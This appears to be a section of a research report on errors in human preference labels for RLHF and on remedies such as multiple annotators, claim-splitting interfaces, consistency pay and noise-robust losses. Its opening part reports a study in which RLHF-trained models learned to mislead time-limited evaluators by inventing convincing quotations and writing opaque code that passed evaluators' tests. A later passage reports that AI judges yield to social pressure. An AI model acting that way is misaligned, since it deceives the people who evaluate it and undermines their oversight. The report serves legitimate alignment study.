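*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two tasks with known answers to test whether training on human feedback makes a model more correct or only more convincing. It is the study closest to real working conditions, and it put the time limit on the people who judged the finished model.

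In the first task, a model read a question about a long story, chose one of two answers and argued for it. The researchers hired 35 people through Upwork and gave them three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, or about 3,750 words. An evaluator reading 240 words a minute could read about a fifth of a story in that time. In the second task, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. Evaluators earned more for correct decisions in both tasks.

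The researchers trained the question-answering model once with a reward model built for the task and once with a general reward model trained on public votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models. For programming, they noticed that evaluators tended to take a shortcut, writing two or three simple tests and accepting a program that passed them. They built this shortcut into the reward by rewarding the model for passing the two easiest tests available.

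| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases while correctness barely changed. In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance after training. Their effort did not fall. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training. On the programs, they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

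The trained question-answering model made up more convincing evidence. In one argument about academic publishing, it invented quotations full of statistics, and an evaluator wrote that these showed the answer was correct. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests, and its faulty programs often passed all of them. One of these programs passed 26.8% of the full set of tests. The earlier model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3%, but its code was clear enough for evaluators to find the mistake.

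When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem.

However, later work casts doubt on the question-answering results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the study's code and found that the reward models never saw the story. The language model saw only the beginning during training, and GPT-4o estimated that this was too little to answer the question in about 86% to 88% of cases. In those cases, training could improve only how persuasive the answers sounded, because neither model had enough of the story to determine the right answer.

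Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, but gave both models the whole story, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the pattern of rising reward with falling accuracy disappeared. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators. Their run also does not show that the missing text caused the original result, because the pattern was still absent when they used the newer model with stories cut short, as in the original.

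The original researchers replied that limited information was part of the design, since real evaluators cannot check everything either. This is a fair defence of hiding the story from the reward model, because someone with three minutes to read 3,750 words is not much better off than someone who has no story. But it doesn't excuse hiding the story from the language model, which in practice would normally have the document it was asked about.

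The programming result is stronger evidence because the reward was based on a shortcut that the researchers had seen evaluators take. However, about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun that experiment with corrections. In the experiment they did rerun, they gave the full story to both the language model and the reward model, so it cannot show whether a grader's lack of time is enough on its own to teach a well-informed model to bluff.

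## Which remedies improve the data, and what do they cost?

A laboratory can change how annotators work before it collects labels, or try to limit the harm from wrong labels afterwards. Changing how annotators work can prevent many kinds of error, but a project near its deadline doesn't have time for it. Fixes made after collection are quicker, but each relies on an assumption about which labels are wrong.

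### Several annotators for each answer

The chip company NVIDIA greatly raised agreement between annotators by spending heavily on collection. Its first dataset of rated answers, *HelpSteer* (2023), used about 200 US annotators, who took a training course that ended with a test on 35 answers. One person rated each answer. Its successor, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), used about 1,000 annotators from Scale AI, and at least three of them rated each answer on five qualities. If their helpfulness ratings were more than two points apart on the five-point scale, two more people rated the answer, and NVIDIA kept the three ratings closest to one another.

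The team also worked with Scale to clarify how the guidelines applied to awkward cases, such as unclear prompts. At least two people reviewed every annotation, and Scale removed work by annotators who consistently disagreed with others. Finally, the researchers dropped the roughly 10% of samples whose helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two points. The table shows agreement at each stage, measured with a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses.

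| Quality | At first | After the changes | After the last filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.43 |

Some of this rise would have happened even if the annotators had judged no better. If five people choose between two answers by tossing coins, at least three will always match, so keeping only the three most similar choices produces perfect agreement. NVIDIA's procedure was less extreme, because answers had an average of 3.41 annotators and so only about a fifth of them had five. But those were the answers on which people disagreed most, so dropping their outliers would have raised kappa considerably.

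The clearer guidelines probably helped too. Agreement on coherence more than doubled after the team settled whether annotators should consider earlier turns of the conversation, though removing poor annotators could explain part of that gain. The gain came before the last filter, which selected samples by their helpfulness ratings. That filter hardly changed agreement on complexity or verbosity, so selecting samples this way seems to do little for qualities other than helpfulness. NVIDIA made the changes together, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

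The study of diverging preferences compared which answer each person preferred and found agreement of only 0.39 on HelpSteer2. The published figure of 0.79 comes from an easier test, whether two people give the same answer a similar rating, so it overstates how much people agree about which answer is better.

The resulting data still trained a good reward model. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 88.8% on RewardBench after training on HelpSteer2's 10,000 or so pairs, compared with 73.9% after training on Anthropic's much larger dataset and 66.1% on the original HelpSteer. The labels may not explain all of the improvement, since the answers in HelpSteer2 came from stronger models. Annotators also seem to have relied less on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its helpfulness rating fell from 0.20 in HelpSteer to 0.08 in HelpSteer2, though the change in the answers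 could also have caused this.

Few projects on a deadline could afford NVIDIA's annotation process. The team discarded about half of the annotations it collected and kept three for each answer, so each published pair took the work of roughly six people. At $15 an hour and the 8.2 minutes assumed earlier for a careful comparison, wages come to about $12 a pair, or $1.2 million for 100,000 pairs, not including reviewers' pay.

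### Comparing claims instead of paragraphs

It costs less to make the answers easier for annotators to read. In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built an interface that uses GPT-4 to split two answers into short claims, each with one piece of information. It shows claims less relevant to the user's question in paler grey and draws lines between similar claims in the two answers. Annotators can still see the full text.

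The researchers tested the new interface on 160 people from Prolific, each of whom compared five pairs with it and five with an ordinary one. Their choices matched the labels in Anthropic's dataset 66.3% of the time with the new interface and 61.6% with the ordinary one. This gain of 4.7 points rose to 6.4 when the researchers left out people who were completely certain of their choices. Comparisons took an average of 18 seconds longer with the new interface.

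If the gain is real, it is well worth the money. When errors are random, the information in a label grows with the square of how far its accuracy is above 50%, so moving from 11.6 to 16.3 points above 50% nearly doubles the information in each label. The extra 18 seconds per pair would add 500 hours, or $7,500 in wages, to a project of 100,000 pairs.

The study used only ten pairs, though, so its result may not hold for other pairs. It probably does hold for other people, since there were 160 participants. By the rough estimate given earlier, about a quarter of Anthropic's labels are wrong, so two or three of the ten "correct" answers may have been wrong. Shi and colleagues also left out pairs that needed specialist knowledge and pairs whose answers differed by more than 30 words, so their experiment can't show whether the interface stops annotators from choosing by length.

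One participant warned that analysing split-up text could mislead someone who didn't also read the answers as a whole. The researchers say the design is unsuitable for judging tone or style, so annotators judging which of two condolence messages is kinder, for example, should see the messages in full.

### Paying annotators for consistency

An interface won't help if an annotator earns more by ignoring it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose giving each annotator some pairs twice and basing part of their pay on how often the two labels match. They assume that an annotator judges a fraction c of pairs carefully and tosses a coin on the rest. The chance that two labels match is then

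1/2 + c(1 − d)/2

where d allows for careful people who sometimes change their minds. With d at 0.02, an annotator who is careful on 95% of pairs will match on about 97% of repeats, and one who is careful on 80% will match on 89%.

The usual alternative is to have an expert check a sample of each annotator's work. On three of the four datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, even the best possible test of this kind would need 100 to 500 checks per annotator, because many pairs are so close that disagreeing with the expert is weak evidence of low effort. Repeats avoid this problem by comparing each annotator's answers with their own earlier ones.

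The company could pay a fixed bonus to anyone who matches on enough repeats. If the bonus requires 18 matches out of 20, the annotator who is careful on 95% of pairs wins it 97% of the time, but the one who tosses a coin on every fifth pair still wins it 63% of the time. Requiring 93 matches out of 100 changes those figures to 98% and 14%. In the earlier example of 200 annotators and 100,000 pairs, giving each annotator 100 repeats would add 20% to the work.

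Alternatively, the company could raise pay in proportion to the share of matches. Liu and colleagues prove that, with enough repeats, this comes closer than a fixed bonus to the ideal in which the company can see effort directly. Annotators dislike pay that depends on luck, so the company has to compensate them for the risk. Quadrupling the number of repeats cuts the company's shortfall from the ideal to about a quarter with proportional pay, but only to a little under half with a fixed bonus.

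These results come from proofs and simulations, and the model leaves out the most worrying annotators, those who use a shortcut consistently. Someone who always picks the longer answer gives the same label whenever a pair is repeated, and so earns more than a careful colleague. Someone who passes every pair to the same chatbot might too. The company would have to add gold items in which the shorter answer is better, or the scheme would reward shortcut labelling.

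Real workers may not respond to targets as the theory assumes. In the experiment by Hata and colleagues, a stricter accuracy standard made many workers quit but did not raise average accuracy. Although that experiment set a condition for accepting work and offered no bonus, it suggests that targets may change who stays more than how hard they try.

### Breaks, shared schedules and enforced waiting

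Breaks are the obvious remedy for fatigue, but none of the studies discussed here tested them on preference pairs. A paid break of five minutes in every hour removes a twelfth of the labels. With random errors and a flip rate of 25%, the break makes up for the lost labels if it lowers the rate to 23.9% or less. A laboratory could therefore justify breaks even if they helped only slightly, but it would still have to check that they helped at all.

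Nobody has tested the 48-hour limit on batches that Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend. It has little downside if the annotators have free time, but it could add to the strain on busy ones.

The evidence for making people wait is better. Maddalena's crowdworkers agreed more with experts when the software accepted no answer for the first 30 seconds. A vendor could block a choice between two 500-word answers until enough time has passed to read them. This wouldn't slow down people who would have read both anyway, but others may just look at their phones while they wait.

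### Training losses that allow for errors

Once the labels are in, a laboratory can change the loss, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible. Let w be the answer that the label marks as the winner and l the loser. The ordinary loss L(w,l) is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gives to w being preferred. A label-smoothed loss mixes in a little of the opposite label:

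(1 − s) × L(w,l) + s × L(l,w)

With label smoothing at s = 0.1, the reward model's loss on a single labelled pair is lowest when it gives the preferred response a 90% chance of winning, rather than a chance approaching 100%. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found that smoothing helped on the 10% of pairs with the clearest preferences. Without it, their reward model quickly fitted those pairs perfectly by learning surface patterns.

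A noise-corrected loss subtracts the opposite label instead of adding it. If e is the assumed flip rate, the loss is

[(1 − e) × L(w,l) − e × L(l,w)] / (1 − 2e)

To see why this works, suppose careful annotators would choose A over B. A share 1 − e of the labels says so, and a share e says the reverse. Averaging the top line of the formula over both kinds of label gives

(1 − e)[(1 − e)L(A,B) − eL(B,A)] + e[(1 − e)L(B,A) − eL(A,B)] = (1 − 2e)L(A,B)

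The terms in L(B,A) cancel, and dividing by 1 − 2e leaves the loss that correct labels would have given. The correction is exact only on average. On a pair with a single label, training can lower this loss without limit by pushing the two scores further apart, so the developer has to prevent this, for example by stopping training early.

Both losses use one number for every pair, which assumes that a wrong label is equally likely whatever the answers contain. The table compares a case where this holds, because 15% of labels flip at random, with one where it fails, because 30% of labels follow length. As in the earlier example, following length also makes 15% of all labels wrong. In both cases, s and e are 0.15 and the reward model has unlimited data.

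| Loss | Estimate of a true 80% preference, random flips | Estimate for the longer of two equally good answers, labels that follow length |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.0% | 65.0% |
| Smoothed | 64.7% | 60.5% |
| Corrected | 80.0% | 71.4% |

The corrected loss recovers the true preference after random flips, but it makes the length bias worse. Its formula pushes every estimate away from 50%, including those that should have been 50%. The unearned bonus for length grows from 0.62 to 0.92 Bradley-Terry points. Smoothing can't reduce this bonus without also shrinking real preferences. The corrected loss can therefore do more harm than the ordinary one when a developer has the right error rate but is wrong about where the errors fall.

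Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, raise a different objection. The corrected loss is the basis of rDPO, a method that Ray Chowdhury and colleagues proposed in 2024, and it needs a precise flip rate, which developers rarely know. Their alternative is

−log[(exp(m) + a) / (exp(m) + 1)]

where m is the labelled winner's score minus the loser's, and a is e/(1 − e). The main difference is in how it treats labels that the reward model strongly contradicts. If the labelled winner scores five points lower than the loser, the ordinary loss pulls on the scores with 99% of its maximum force. With e at 20%, the new loss pulls with about 2% of that force, so the reward model more or less ignores the label.

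That is sensible if such labels are usually mistakes. But if many annotators judge answers by length, the reward model will learn to prefer long answers, and it may then ignore careful labels that favour short ones.

The researchers prove that the new loss still finds the right preferences when the developer's guess is higher than the true flip rate. The proof assumes that careful annotators would all choose the same answer. When they disagree, a high guess exaggerates the majority's view. If they split 60 to 40 and no labels are wrong, a guess of 30% turns the 60% into 75%, and a guess of 40% turns it into 100%. For the rice question, where people disagreed about how much explanation they wanted, a guess of 40% would erase the preference of 40% of them.

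### Can a reward model spot its annotators' mistakes?

Developers can try to find the individual wrong labels instead of assuming one error rate for every pair. Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained ten reward models on Anthropic's data, each with the pairs in a different order. For each pair, they averaged the ten margins between the chosen and the rejected answer. The average was below zero for about 25% of pairs, so the models tended to prefer the rejected answer despite having trained on the label.

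Many other pairs had an average near zero. In one, neither answer is clearly the wrong choice. A user asks for help with an outdoor running routine, and one answer asks what kind of running interests them, while the other asks what kind of programme they want.

The researchers compared the margins with GPT-4's choices on pairs they had kept out of training. GPT-4 agreed with the annotator on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest margins, 54.4% of those with margins near zero and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. Reward models trained only on the lowest-margin 20% of the training pairs did worse than chance at predicting other human labels. Reversing the labels on those training pairs made the models do better than chance.

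Labels that contradict a reward model's predictions also contradict the rest of the data, but they may still be correct. In the earlier example, 30% of the labels in a dataset follow length. If 60% of careful annotators prefer the shorter answer in a pair, that answer gets only 42% of the labels. A well-fitted reward model will therefore score the longer answer higher, and a developer who flips the labels that disagree will make every label favor the longer answer. Anthropic's data may contain further contradictions because it combines labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness. If a model learned mostly from one kind of label, its predictions may contradict those of annotators who followed the instructions for the other.

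GPT-4's agreement is useful outside evidence, but GPT-4 may be biased towards the same responses as the reward models. The result depends on whose labels are used for testing. On the original human labels, the ordinary reward model did better than the ones trained on repaired data, but the repaired models were steadier on GPT-4's labels. Wang, Zheng and colleagues conclude that the ordinary model had learned the annotators' mistakes. That is plausible, but someone who trusted the annotators more than GPT-4 would conclude that the repair had removed real preferences. The researchers also used GPT-4 to compare the final language models, and found a clear improvement on harmful requests and a smaller one on helpful conversations.

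A laboratory could settle the question for its own data by mixing 300 pairs the reward model flagged with 300 random ones and giving them to fresh annotators, with the original labels hidden and no time limit. If the new annotators reversed the flagged labels much more often than the random ones, the reward model would be a good guide to errors. If they mainly reversed the flagged labels that favoured long answers, and upheld those that favoured short ones, the reward model would have learned the original annotators' shortcut.

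### Sending people to the hardest pairs

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model to choose which labels people should check. GPT-4o first labels every pair, and the system trains a reward model on those labels. It then flips the labels that conflict most with the reward model's scores and sends the next most doubtful ones to people. Finally, it trains a new reward model on the human labels and the AI labels that seem most reliable, and repeats the process.

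On Anthropic's data, the reward model's accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6% after people labelled 6% of the pairs. On Reddit summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% after they labelled 7%. Having people label the same number of randomly chosen pairs hardly helped.

In a further experiment, accuracy rose only from 75.0% to 75.7% over five rounds when the system used its own uncertainty estimates without human labels. With human labels, accuracy reached 87.7%. It reached only 75.8% when the system had human labels but neither gave them extra weight nor left out the uncertain AI labels.

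Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues also trained language models on the different sets of labels. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare the trained models' answers with those of the starting model.

| Source of labels | Wins, Anthropic's data | Wins, Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling doubtful pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
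| People alone | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The combination beat even the full set of human labels. The researchers suggest that leaving out doubtful pairs also removed some human errors and biases, but Claude may simply have favoured a model trained on another AI's choices.

For 100,000 pairs, carefully labelling 6% would take 820 hours and cost about $12,300, compared with $205,000 for labelling all of them. But this study used the labels already in the datasets as its human labels and treated them as correct. An accuracy of 89.6% would be impossible if a quarter of the test labels were wrong at random, so the pairs it used were probably labelled more accurately than Anthropic's data as a whole. The study shows how reliable human labels can correct an AI's mistakes, but not how to correct hurried human labels. If tired annotators labelled the 6%, their mistakes would fall on the hardest pairs, and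 the system would give those mistakes extra weight.

### AI labellers

An AI doesn't tire and can label every pair within a day. The results above suggest that it can replace people much better on some tasks than on others. GPT-4o's labels were almost as good as human ones for training a model to summarise Reddit posts, but training on its labels for Anthropic's conversations didn't improve the starting model. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones would probably do better.

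AI judges can also yield too easily. Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* tested fifteen of them as well as human participants, and under social pressure the median judge accepted a reversed version of its own preference 91.4% of the time. A laboratory that has an AI review human labels should therefore hide each label until the AI has made its own choice. Otherwise the AI may approve whatever the annotator clicked.

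Processing mistakes can ruin AI labels too, as the scoring bug in UltraFeedback did. The bug affected nearly half of all examples, so reading ten at random would have given a 99.9% chance of seeing at least one affected pair. Checking labels against the written answers, pair by pair, takes very little effort and is as necessary for AI labels as for those bought from a vendor.

### What is still possible days before delivery

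A team with only a few days left can still correct some labels, though it can't run a pilot or collect its data again. The 200 annotators in the earlier example could carefully relabel about 17,500 pairs in two six-hour days. The team should first read 100 random pairs itself, which takes one person about 14 hours, and count how often the longer answer won. If the errors look random, changing the loss function may be enough. If they follow a cue such as length or tone, the annotators should use their remaining hours to relabel pairs in which the label agrees with that cue, because the shortcut's errors will be among them.

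| Remedy | Fault it addresses | Evidence | Cost | Possible in the last days? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot and clearer guidelines | Vague criteria | Agreement rose in HelpSteer2, alongside other changes | About a week in the earlier example | No |
| Three to five annotators, without outliers | Random errors | As above, and part of the rise is automatic | About $12 a pair at HelpSteer2's discard rate | For a small subset |
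| Splitting answers into claims | Missed details | Experiment with 160 people but only ten pairs | 18 seconds a pair, plus software | Only if the tool is ready |
| Pay for consistency | Guessing | Proofs and simulations | 20% more labels for 100 repeats each | No |
| Paid breaks | Fatigue | Untested on preference pairs | A twelfth of working hours | Yes |
| Labelling each batch together | Drift | A correlation in one project on tweets | Mostly scheduling | Yes, for new batches |
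| Minimum viewing time | Clicking without reading | Experiments on document relevance | Almost nothing for careful readers | Yes, for new labels |
| Smoothed loss | Overconfidence | Helped on pairs with clear preferences | One training run | Yes |
| Corrected loss | Random flips | Exact on average if the flip rate is right | One training run | Yes, but not if errors follow a cue |
| Flipping doubted labels | Labels that contradict the rest | GPT-4 mostly agreed with the flips | Ten reward models | Yes, after a blind check |
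| People relabel doubtful pairs | AI errors on hard pairs | Large gains, with existing human labels taken as correct | About $12,300 for 6% of 100,000 pairs | Yes |
| AI labels every pair | Shortage of time | Close to human labels on summaries, worse on conversations | Computing, plus human checks | Yes |
| Reading a random sample | Bugs and obvious shortcuts | People found the UltraFeedback bug by hand | About 14 hours for 100 pairs | Yes, and first |
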